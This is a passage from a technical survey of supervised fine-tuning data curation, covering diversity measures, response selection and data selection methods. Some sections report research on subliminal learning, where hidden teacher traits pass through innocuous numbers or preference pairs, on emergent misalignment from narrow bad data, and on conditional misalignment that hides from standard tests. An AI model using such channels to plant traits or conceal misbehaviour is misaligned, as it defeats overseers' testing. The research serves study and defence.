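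The token method measures a set's diversity as the share it contains of the tokens that occur between 10 and 500 times in the data. This range excludes more frequent tokens, which are mostly articles, prepositions and word fragments, and rarer ones, which are mostly names and typing errors.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set and had Nemotron compare the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means the two were equally good. For each method, the table gives the fitted change in score between the least and the most diverse set.

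| What was varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of prompts | +2.37 | +1.67 | +1.45 |
| Tags of prompts | +4.93 | +3.75 | +2.07 |
| Tokens in prompts | −5.45 | −2.83 | −1.80 |
| Topics of responses | +0.73 | +0.97 | +0.59 |
| Tags of responses | +3.61 | +1.71 | +2.00 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.35 | +6.68 | +10.06 |

More topics and more kinds of request helped a little, and the benefit shrank as the sets grew. It may have shrunk because a set of 30,000 examples drawn from 117,000 can't be as narrow as a set of 10,000. More varied tokens in the prompts made the models worse. Li and colleagues suggest that models need to see the same phrases recur in instructions to learn what those phrases mean. Alternatively, a set chosen for unusual vocabulary may contain more odd prompts, such as pasted documents and lists of products. The experiment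 cannot separate the two explanations.

Token variety in the responses had the largest effect. The loss covers only the response, so variety there changes the training targets directly. Response length could have contributed to this effect, since longer responses contain more tokens and average length had a correlation of 0.73 with the score across the sets of 10,000. But the trend remained when Li and colleagues restricted all sets to responses of about 500 tokens.

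Nemotron both wrote the responses and judged the results, so the evaluation could have favoured models that imitate it closely. The researchers repeated part of the evaluation with GPT-4o and a Qwen model as judges and found a similar trend. Counting whole words instead of the model's own tokens gave no clear benefit, which is puzzling because words should have worked almost as well if a rich vocabulary were what helped. The finding is promising but still unexplained.

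### Quality against diversity

Choosing the best examples tends to make a dataset narrower, because examples with high ratings are often alike. Bukharin and colleagues measured the trade-off with an algorithm called QDIT, one of several selection methods that include a term for diversity. It builds a set one example at a time, each time adding the example *a* with the highest value of

$$f(a \mid A, \alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\, d(a \mid A) + \alpha\, q(a)$$

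Here *d*(*a* | *A*) is the amount by which *a* would raise the facility location score of the set *A* chosen so far, and *q*(*a*) is a quality rating from ChatGPT or a reward model. The algorithm selects by quality alone when α = 1 and by diversity alone when α = 0. In the example with four topics, a second prompt on a topic already covered would add only 0.1 to the facility location score, compared with 20.1 for the first prompt on a new topic, so it would need a far higher rating to be chosen.

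The researchers selected between 1,000 and 10,000 examples from each of five pools and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. Claude 2 compared the fine-tuned models' answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. The winning score is 1 plus the difference between wins and losses as a share of all comparisons, so 1.2 means wins exceeded losses by 20 percentage points. The researchers also measured the worst case, the score on the 10% of prompts where a reward model rated each model's answers lowest.

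| Pool | Selection | All prompts | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (1.3 million) | Random | 1.138 | 1.074 |
| | Quality only | 1.224 | 1.175 |
| | QDIT | 1.226 | 1.280 |
| LMSYS (1 million) | Random | 1.113 | 1.057 |
| | Quality only | 1.198 | 1.052 |
| | QDIT | 1.224 | 1.149 |
| Mixed (270,000) | Random | 0.899 | 0.940 |
| | Quality only | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| | QDIT | 0.987 | 0.973 |

On the two largest pools, adding diversity changed the average only slightly but clearly improved the worst case. Across all five pools, QDIT raised the average reward-model rating by 1.5% and the worst-case rating by 5.2% compared with selection by quality alone. This pattern is plausible, since a narrow dataset does the most harm on requests unlike anything in it. But on the mixed pool, QDIT had a lower worst-case winning score than selection by quality alone, and on Alpaca it did slightly worse than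 random selection in the worst case.

Quality mattered more than diversity on average. Selecting for quality alone raised the average rating by 11.6% over random selection, but that gain may be inflated, since the evaluation used reward-model ratings and so did selection in most of the pools. Values of α between 0.5 and 0.9 usually worked best. Selecting purely for coverage also brings in a pool's bad examples, and results dropped markedly at 0.1, when diversity was almost the only criterion.

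### What else changes with diversity

Outside artificial tasks, a more diverse dataset usually differs from a less diverse one in other ways. Its responses may be better or longer, or its prompts may be more similar to those in the test. Any of these differences could produce a correlation between diversity and performance.

The largest comparison of diversity measures has this problem with quality. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on them and scored the results on two chat benchmarks. They repeated the exercise with 25 datasets and Qwen-2.5-7B. They also proposed a measure of their own, NovelSum:

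$$\mathrm{NovelSum} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha} \sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\, d(x_i, x_j)$$

The distance *d* between two examples gets more weight if *x*ⱼ is among the nearest neighbours of *x*ᵢ (π is its rank) and if *x*ⱼ lies in a crowded region (σ is the local density). The density term reflects the idea that two mathematics problems can have similar embeddings and still teach different things. The exponents set the strength of the two effects, and the researchers used α = 1 and β = 0.5. The table shows how closely some of the measures correlated with performance, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

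| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Word counts were useless here. Facility location worked with one model but failed with the other, where it gave nearly all the datasets the same score. A measure that appears reliable with one model may therefore not work with another.

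Some of these correlations are probably too high. Yang and colleagues did not filter examples by quality, but they compared samples from different sources. Company employees wrote Dolly, an early OpenAI model generated Alpaca's responses, and ChatGPT generated those in ShareGPT. Models trained on Dolly or Alpaca did much worse than models trained on the researchers' main pool, and response quality may explain this as well as prompt variety does. Some sets also had only 100 distinct examples, repeated many times. Such extreme cases raise a correlation without showing that a measure can distinguish between two reasonable datasets. NovelSum's correlation also depends on its settings, falling to 0.76 on Llama when β = 1.

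The embeddings also limited what the study could detect. Yang and colleagues removed examples with too little English text and computed each embedding from at most 256 tokens, so differences in language or in the later turns of a long conversation could hardly affect the scores.

Length may also confound Lu and colleagues' finding that more complex examples make better training data. They tagged each query in a conversation separately and counted tags per conversation, so a "complex" example may just be a long one with many turns. Their test of diversity is less vulnerable to this problem because they held the number of tags constant.

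Pandia and colleagues found a strong link between coverage and accuracy on three multiple-choice datasets, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. The correlations are negative because a lower divergence means better coverage. They seem to have pooled subsets ranging from 1% to 75% of the data. A larger subset resembles the full dataset more closely and also trains a better model, so part of the link may be due to size.

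Similarity to the test prompts is the hardest of these to rule out, because it may be the main way diversity helps. Bukharin and colleagues found that QDIT's sets usually contained a closer match to the test prompts than sets chosen by quality alone. One test prompt asked for help with a short video. The closest example in the quality-based set was unrelated, and the model trained on that set only repeated the user's requirements. QDIT's set included a request for a short video about nutrition, and the model trained on it gave useful suggestions.

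In another *ONLY-IF* experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, programming and logic problems, and on a mixture of UltraInteract and the more general OpenOrca. A model trained on 20,000 mixed examples averaged 44.9 over all the benchmarks, compared with 41.7 for a model trained on 80,000 UltraInteract examples. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the mixed model scored 43.9 and the UltraInteract model 24.7. Without IFEval, the UltraInteract model had the higher average, 51.6 to 49.0. The experiment therefore does not show that variety improved the model's reasoning, but OpenOrca did supply a kind of request that UltraInteract lacked, much as the 30 dialogues did for LIMA.

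Some recent measures of diversity take the target task into account. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, each of which often corresponds to a recognisable concept. It identifies the task-relevant features in a large reference collection and defines coverage as the share of them that a dataset also activates. Coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with performance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, 2,000 examples generated to cover missing features matched the result of a synthetic dataset of 300,000. *Prismatic Synthesis*, a 2025 paper on reasoning data, measures diversity without reference to a target task. It computes a Vendi score from the changes that each example would cause in a small model's weights, so examples count as different if they would train the model differently, whatever their wording.

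### When narrower data does as well or better

If diversity helps mainly by covering what users will ask, a model used for one kind of task should need less of it. The programming results above are consistent with this, since the best mixture was 90% code. So is the result of Ivison and colleagues, who trained on a small selection of examples close to the target tasks and matched the performance of training on their full pool.

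Direct comparisons of specialised and general training are often hard to interpret. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to detect phishing emails. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.78 after training on one collection of emails and 0.66 after training on several. Gemma 2 9B reached 0.91 with the varied data, the best result in the study. But each version of Llama was tested on emails like those in its own training data, and the varied test was harder, so the lower score does not show that varied training harmed the model.

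Diversity also does not guarantee that a model will handle cases unlike any in its training. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested this on guard models, which read another model's conversations and flag harmful behaviour. More varied training data reliably helped them detect scheming, which means a model covertly pursuing its own aims. For several other kinds of failure, it made no difference or made detection worse.

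Within a single domain, a random sample may be diverse enough. Pandia and colleagues compared random selection with a method that sorts the data into as many clusters as there are examples to choose and takes one from each. The two methods performed about equally well on their three multiple-choice datasets, but on the much more varied Tülu 3 mixture, the cluster method did better when the subset was small. A small random sample of such a mixture can easily miss the rarer kinds of request.

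## Which responses to train on

A prompt can have many acceptable responses, and the model learns to write like the ones it is trained on. A curator can pay an expert to write a response, take one from a stronger model, or sample several from the model being trained and keep the best.

Correctness is easiest to enforce when a program can check the answer. In those cases, developers often use rejection sampling, drawing several responses to each prompt and discarding those that fail. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) revisited four published comparisons of SFT with on-policy distillation. Better training settings alone raised the SFT scores by 1.3 to 6.9 percentage points. Recipes with rejection sampling scored 7.0, 4.4 and 0.6 points higher than this tuned SFT in three comparisons and 0.8 points lower in the fourth. The recipes also differed in data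 and training budget, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

Most requests to an assistant have no such check, and curators have looked for other measurable signs of a good response.

### Perplexity, length and similarity

Harada and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of SFT datasets. They started 1,070 training runs, of which 1,059 finished, on twelve base models of about seven to nine billion parameters. Four of the models were pretrained mainly on English, four on Chinese and four on Japanese. Of the ten datasets, all in English, three contained general requests, two code, two mathematics and three tasks from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. The main comparison used 1,000 random examples from each dataset. The researchers trained every model both by updating all its weights and with LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that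 freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. They report results on twelve benchmarks, mainly for ten of the models, because evaluation conditions were inconsistent for the other two.

Training on Alpaca or UltraChat, whose responses came from OpenAI's models, raised scores on most benchmarks. LIMA's carefully chosen responses helped less. FLAN lowered most scores, but not the one on Natural Questions, a benchmark whose questions also appear in FLAN. Mathematics data helped with mathematics, and one of the coding datasets helped with a wider range of tasks. Pairs of datasets that worked well together for one model could conflict for another.

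Low perplexity under the base model was the best predictor of these gains. Average length correlated only modestly with them, and textual similarity between a dataset and a benchmark hardly correlated at all (0.112, not statistically significant). Topic still mattered, since mathematics data plainly helped with mathematics.

With only ten datasets, which also differed in their prompts, format and authors, it is hard to tell what perplexity is a proxy for. People wrote most of LIMA's responses, and text written by a model is usually more predictable to other models. FLAN's answers are often a word or two. A cleaner test would hold the prompts fixed and vary only how familiar the responses are.

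### The ratio of response to prompt

*"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) compared four measures of individual examples: total length in tokens, semantic density, alignment and response ratio. Semantic density is higher when a response uses rarer tokens. Alignment here means the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response, which measures how well the response fits the prompt. The response ratio is the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens.

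For each measure, the researchers sorted the examples by score and cut the list into three bins with roughly equal numbers of tokens. They then fine-tuned a separate model on each bin. With two base models, two datasets, four measures and three bins, this came to 48 runs. They judged each fine-tuned model by its perplexity on held-out examples and by the ratings that Claude Sonnet 5 gave to 100 of the model's answers.

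Training on the top bin for response ratio gave the lowest held-out perplexity most consistently. Alignment looked almost as good on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle alignment bin did best. That bin held 49.2% of FLAN's examples with the highest response ratios. In 24 further runs, the researchers removed the top examples on one measure and sorted the rest by the other. Removing the examples with high response ratios eliminated the middle alignment bin's advantage. Removing the examples with high alignment hardly changed the results for response ratio.

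The typical examples in each bin suggest why the measure works.

| Dataset | Bin by response ratio | Median prompt tokens | Median response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | Top | 134.5 | 9 |
| Natural Instructions | Middle and bottom | 162.5 | 1 |
| FLAN | Top | 44 | 24.5 |
| FLAN | Middle and bottom | 113.5 | 3 |

A typical response in the lower bins of Natural Instructions is a single token, such as "Yes" or an option letter, so equal numbers of tokens provided unequal amounts of training signal. Based on the medians, responses make up about 36% of the tokens in FLAN's top bin and under 3% in the others. A model trained to write whole reviews will probably learn more from the same number of tokens than one trained to label reviews as positive.

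The study used one random seed, a tenth of each dataset and only the early part of training. The judge's ratings for the different bins overlapped heavily, so only the result for perplexity on held-out examples is clear. Ouyang and colleagues had found that this kind of measure can stop improving while human ratings keep rising.

Low perplexity seems to mark data that a model can learn from without changing much, and a high response ratio marks data with more to learn per token. Both can help a curator choose between comparable datasets, but neither identifies quality in the ordinary sense. Perplexity can be low for a fluent falsehood and high for a correct proof in an unfamiliar style. A rambling reply to a short question has a higher response ratio than a correct one-word answer, so filtering single examples for a high response ratio would remove correct short answers, which users often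 want.

### Why another model's responses can do harm

One series of experiments took several students that had already been through post-training and trained each on responses from one of several teachers to Alpaca's everyday requests. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at competition mathematics. The training data had little to do with mathematics, and removing the few mathematical prompts made no difference.

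Imitating a weaker teacher explains only part of the loss. Qwen models also got worse at mathematics after training on responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger models. A line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally able.

The perplexity of the teacher's responses was only weakly related to the loss. Lists of three-digit numbers from the teacher had higher perplexity than its chat responses but did much less harm. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that surprising text changes the weights erratically.

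General damage to the weights should appear in every context. To test this, the experimenters trained students with two labels in the prompt, one for the student's own style of response and one for the teacher's. Mathematical ability fell only under the teacher's label.

The experimenters favour a fourth explanation, that the student adopts the teacher's way of reasoning and is bad at it. Qwen models usually lay out their mathematics with headings and formulas, for example, and they stopped doing so after training on the responses of Llama-8B, which rarely does. Several results fit this account:

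- A small amount of training on the student's own earlier chat responses usually restored most of the lost ability.
- When the experimenters began the answer with text from the original Qwen, the retrained Qwen recovered quickly.
- Models that can reason before answering kept their ability if the training covered only answers and the experimenters turned reasoning back on afterwards.
- Students trained on their own responses written in the voice of a pirate lost little, so an odd style alone is not enough to cause the damage.

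Style may be only part of the explanation. Training all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on its own responses, instead of using LoRA, did not fully restore its performance. A retrained Qwen model also still solved fewer hard problems than the original when given 64 attempts at each, though the gap had narrowed.

These results seem to conflict with those of Harada and colleagues, who found that perplexity was the best predictor, but the two sets of experiments started from different models. A model trained with reinforcement learning has a refined way of reasoning that it can lose during fine-tuning, which a base model lacks. For such a model, a curator can mix the model's own responses into the data or have it rewrite the teacher's. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) similarly uses sampling to bring outside data closer to what the model would write, and leaves the SFT loss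 unchanged.

### Human, teacher or the model itself

There is little evidence on whether it helps to have people write the responses. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) found that instructions written by people worked better than instructions written by models, but it paired them with responses from models. In the comparison by Harada and colleagues, LIMA differed from the other datasets in its prompts as well as in who wrote its responses. Human responses are also unlike the text a trained assistant usually produces. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless datasets written by people, and within five to ten training steps the model became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned responses. They count a response as misaligned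 if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts.

A model's own responses avoid the change of style, but they mostly contain what it can already do. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) compared the options on mathematics and coding. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lowered its scores on some hard benchmarks. Training it on its own correct responses gave minimal gains on the harder tasks. Training it on 6,000 of its failed attempts, each followed by its own correction, raised average accuracy by 7.8%, more than 15,000 examples of either other kind.

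Self-generated data can also go out of date as the model changes during training. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reason more briefly by sampling eight responses to each question and keeping those that were correct and short enough. Sampling fresh responses throughout training shortened the model's reasoning and maintained its accuracy. Training on larger batches collected in advance by the same procedure shortened the reasoning only modestly and reduced accuracy substantially.

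On-policy distillation can also let a model learn from expert answers without copying them. The teacher is a copy of the model that is given the expert's answer. In a test of learning new knowledge, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports 89% strict accuracy for this method and 80% for SFT.

However, SFT on outside data need not cause forgetting, and how aggressively a model is trained on responses can matter as much as who wrote them. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a mild round of SFT raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 44.8% to 51.2% with essentially no loss elsewhere. An aggressive round lowered it to 42.0% and also cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 43.6% to 36.4%.

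### Loss of variety

A model asked for a story a hundred times may write nearly the same one each time. Researchers call this mode collapse, and SFT can contribute to it. If each prompt has one target response and training repeats it many times, the loss keeps falling as the model concentrates probability on that response.

One measure of variety is the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples are the same. If a model gives four answers equally often, the collision probability is 0.25. If one answer has a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, it is 0.73. Skobelev and Fithian (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared a fine-tuned model's collision probability with that of the population its training data came from. They showed that SFT has no built-in bias towards too little variety. A model trained on limited data can end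 up with too little or too much variety, but with enough data its variety approaches that of the population. So a student trained on a teacher's repetitive responses will become repetitive too, however much data it gets.

Results from full training pipelines also suggest that the data affects output variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same three stages. The line that writes reasoning traces lost most of its variety during SFT, while the line that answers directly lost most of it in the preference training that followed. Another model, which went straight from pretraining to RL, kept at least 71% of the base model's variety on every task.

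Less variety in a model's responses can limit later RL, which improves the model by rewarding the best of its different attempts. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) changed the SFT loss to preserve variety at selected tokens. After RL, the average score on eight mathematics benchmarks was higher than with the ordinary loss, by 2.06 points for one model and 1.20 points for another.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

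A teacher model can pass on traits to a student through responses unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a particular animal, such as cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard every response that contains anything but numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the system prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal.

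In one version, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The effect was strongest for LoRA adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also nearly disappeared when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training, with 12.9% of answers naming a wolf.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the teacher's system prompt shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student built from the same model can reproduce those numbers most easily by learning the same shift, which also changes its answers about animals. They found that adding the shift to an untrained model made it express the preference, and that undoing the shift in the student removed over half of the effect. Traits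 they could not produce by adding a shift, such as a fondness for giraffes, did not transfer either.

On this account, transfer between different models should be weak, because each represents concepts in its own way. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is usually weak but does occur. They trained many small students, mostly of 160 million parameters, and counted those that were more likely to name the animal than any control student was. The table shows how common these students were and their median gain in percentage points.

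| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

They also observed transfer when they trained all the weights, so the effect is not limited to LoRA. It is still unclear how often the transfer occurs in ordinary training.

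A trait can also survive several rounds of distillation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a chain of models, each only on numbers written by the previous one. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The next model did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. Without its usual system prompt, the tenth model never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed the trait. The researchers had picked two of their three starting teachers because most of their responses passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical.

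Preference data can pass on a teacher model's hidden traits, as number sequences can. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studied ordinary preference pairs selected because a teacher with a hidden trait would favour them. The pairs looked unrelated to the trait, yet training on them produced it, even in students of a different kind from the teacher. Reading or filtering responses therefore cannot guarantee that they are free of a teacher's traits. A curator also needs to know which model wrote them and how it behaves. A teacher unrelated to the student carries less risk.

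### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

Training on visibly bad responses can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without any warning to the user. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the coding requests said that the insecure code was for a security course.

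Wang and colleagues reproduced the result with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on correct responses in each subject did not produce the effect. Subtly wrong advice, which reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In mixtures of good and bad responses, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

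Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, extended the test to eight open models and thirteen datasets. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and excluded items on the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good responses. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad responses were the cause, rather than the prompts or the fine-tuning itself. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

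The leading explanation is that bad responses are evidence about the kind of character who would write them. A model learns many characters in pretraining, and becoming more like a malicious one makes it more likely to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Nadaf found a set of directions linked to reckless characters in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before it was trained on any bad responses. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

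Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o with just 120 examples of secure code, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that good data can hide the problem instead of removing it. They trained models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4% of the time. They then added a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code did not remove the effect either.

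A few bad demonstrations in a large, otherwise clean dataset could therefore produce a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves on prompts that resemble those demonstrations. Developers who find such examples after training should test the model with prompts of the same form and subject, as well as with general questions.

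## Selecting and mixing examples

Developers who start with a pool of several million demonstrations can't read them all, so they often use a program to select as many as they can train on, a number called the budget. Papers that propose a selection method often report that training on a small selection worked better than training on the whole pool. A random sample of the same size is a fairer comparison, because it shows whether the method helped or a smaller dataset was enough.

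### Scores for single examples

Some methods score examples by how hard they are for the model. *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) introduced a widely used score of this kind, Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD). It divides the loss on a response *A* with the prompt *Q* in the input by the loss on the same response without the prompt:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

Suppose a response has a loss of 2.0 on its own. If the prompt lowers the loss to 0.6, the score is 0.3, and the model can already predict much of the response from the prompt. If the loss only falls to 1.8, the score is 0.9, and the model can probably learn more from the example. A score above 1 means that the prompt made the response harder to predict, so the response may not fit the prompt. In the original procedure, a curator trains the model briefly on about 1,000 examples from different clusters of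 prompts, scores the whole pool with it and keeps the examples with high scores. This risks keeping bad responses, since they can also be hard to predict.

Another approach is to have a language model grade the examples. DEITA, the method from *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023), grades both the complexity of the instruction and the quality of the response. Its developers had ChatGPT rewrite examples to make them more complex or better, and then grade the versions. They trained smaller models on these grades so that scoring a whole pool would be cheap. Selection then works as follows:

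1. Score every example for complexity and quality, and sort the pool by the combined score.
2. Take the example at the top.
3. Go down the list and add each example unless its embedding is too close to that of one already chosen.
4. Stop when the budget is full.

The third step serves the same purpose as the diversity term in QDIT.

### Scores for a target task

IFD and DEITA take no account of what the model will be used for. Targeted methods start from a few sample tasks, called queries, and search the pool for examples that should help with them.

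*LESS* (2024) estimates this help from gradients. The gradient of an example's loss shows how the loss would change with each of the model's weights, and so in which direction training on the example would push them. If an example pushes the weights in the same direction as a query does, training on it should also lower the loss on the query. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) breaks the procedure into three steps. The curator first trains the model with LoRA on a random part of the pool and saves a checkpoint after each pass. At each checkpoint, the curator computes gradients for every query and every pool example and compresses them with a random projection. The last step compares them. In the notation of *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), slightly simplified, the influence of a pool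 example *z* on a query *q* is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(q, z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \cos\big(g_t(q),\, u_t(z)\big)$$

Here *g* is the query's gradient at checkpoint *t*, *u* is the update the optimizer would make after training on *z*, and η is the learning rate at that stage. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Representation-based data similarity (RDS) is simpler, because it needs no gradients and no preliminary training. It runs each example through a model and compares the model's internal states. Ivison and colleagues developed a version called RDS+, which turns a text of *L* tokens into a single vector:

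$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

The vector *h* is the state of the last layer at token *i*. In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because each state reflects only the text up to its own token. A pool example's score for a query is the cosine between their vectors.

The method then cycles through the queries, selecting for each the most similar example still available. When selecting for several tasks, it cycles through the tasks in the same way. When Ivison and colleagues instead averaged the scores across tasks, the result fell from 50.9 to 47.9, because similarity scores were higher for mathematics than for chat, so mathematics examples displaced chat examples.

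### Two methods from 2026

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, measure whether an example helps the model when it is placed in the prompt. For each candidate *a*, they find related examples, group them into clusters and take the most complex one from each cluster as a probe. The candidate's in-context influence on a probe *b* is the amount by which it lowers the probe's IFD:

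$$\mathrm{ICI}(a \to b) = \mathrm{IFD}(b) - \mathrm{IFD}(b \mid a)$$

A candidate's influence on a probe is the amount by which it lowers the probe's IFD, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 gives an influence of 0.2. Han and Huang average these values over the probes, giving more weight to probes that are less similar to the candidate, and then apply a diversity filter like DEITA's. In-context influence measures something different from difficulty. The top 10% of Alpaca examples on each measure overlapped by 10.1%, about what chance would produce.

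With a tenth of the data, their method beat training on the full dataset in all four combinations of model and pool. Its lead over IFD was small, and IFD did better in one combination. The main experiments have no random baseline, but in a separate medical test the method scored far higher than a random selection of the same size. The random selection did surprisingly badly, though. Llama 3.1 scored 45.7% on MMLU's medical questions when trained on it, compared with 71.3% when trained on the full dataset, so that particular draw or training run may have gone wrong.

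Answer divergence looks only at how the model responds to a prompt. In their method, ADG, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, sample five answers to each prompt at a high temperature, which makes the sampling more random, and turn each answer into a vector of length 1. The score is

$$s = (1 - \lambda)\big(1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2\big) + \lambda \left(1 - \frac{\gamma_1}{\sum_k \gamma_k}\right)$$

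The first part measures how far the answers spread around their mean μ. The second is the share of the variation outside its main direction, where γ₁ is the variation along that direction. For example, with λ set to 0.4, if four answers form two identical pairs that have nothing in common with each other, the parts are 0.5 and 0, and the score is 0.30. If all four are unrelated, the parts are 0.75 and 0.67, and the score is 0.72. The researchers then choose the highest-scoring prompts within each of 1,000 clusters.

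ADG beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.5 points, averaged over five runs, when each was used to choose 10,000 fine-tuning examples from pools of 52,000 to 100,000. It won in all six combinations of model and pool, but the result depends heavily on the settings. With Llama 3 and the Alpaca pool, ADG scored 50.9 with 1,000 clusters but 45.2 with 200 and 45.9 with 2,000, both slightly below random selection at 46.1. Such a sharp peak suggests that the settings were partly fitted to the benchmarks, although the same settings also won on the other pools and with the other model.

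Both models had already been post-trained. For every pool, the second model, Qwen2.5, scored lower after training on the full pool than after training on a random subset of it. Some of ADG's advantage may therefore come from choosing examples that harm the model less.

A curator can also repair a flawed example instead of dropping it. *Cure-SFT* removes redundant examples, has teacher models label the rest good, useless or fixable, and corrects the fixable ones. *Cure-SFT* reports better results with 10% of the data than with all of it.

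### Comparisons with random selection

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six selection methods on two large pools. OpenHermes has over a million examples, mostly synthetic, and the English part of WildChat has about 440,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They selected 10,000 examples with each method, made five random draws of the same size and fine-tuned two base models. The table gives average benchmark scores for some of the methods.

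| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws (lowest to highest) | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Highest loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
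| Length, within clusters | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

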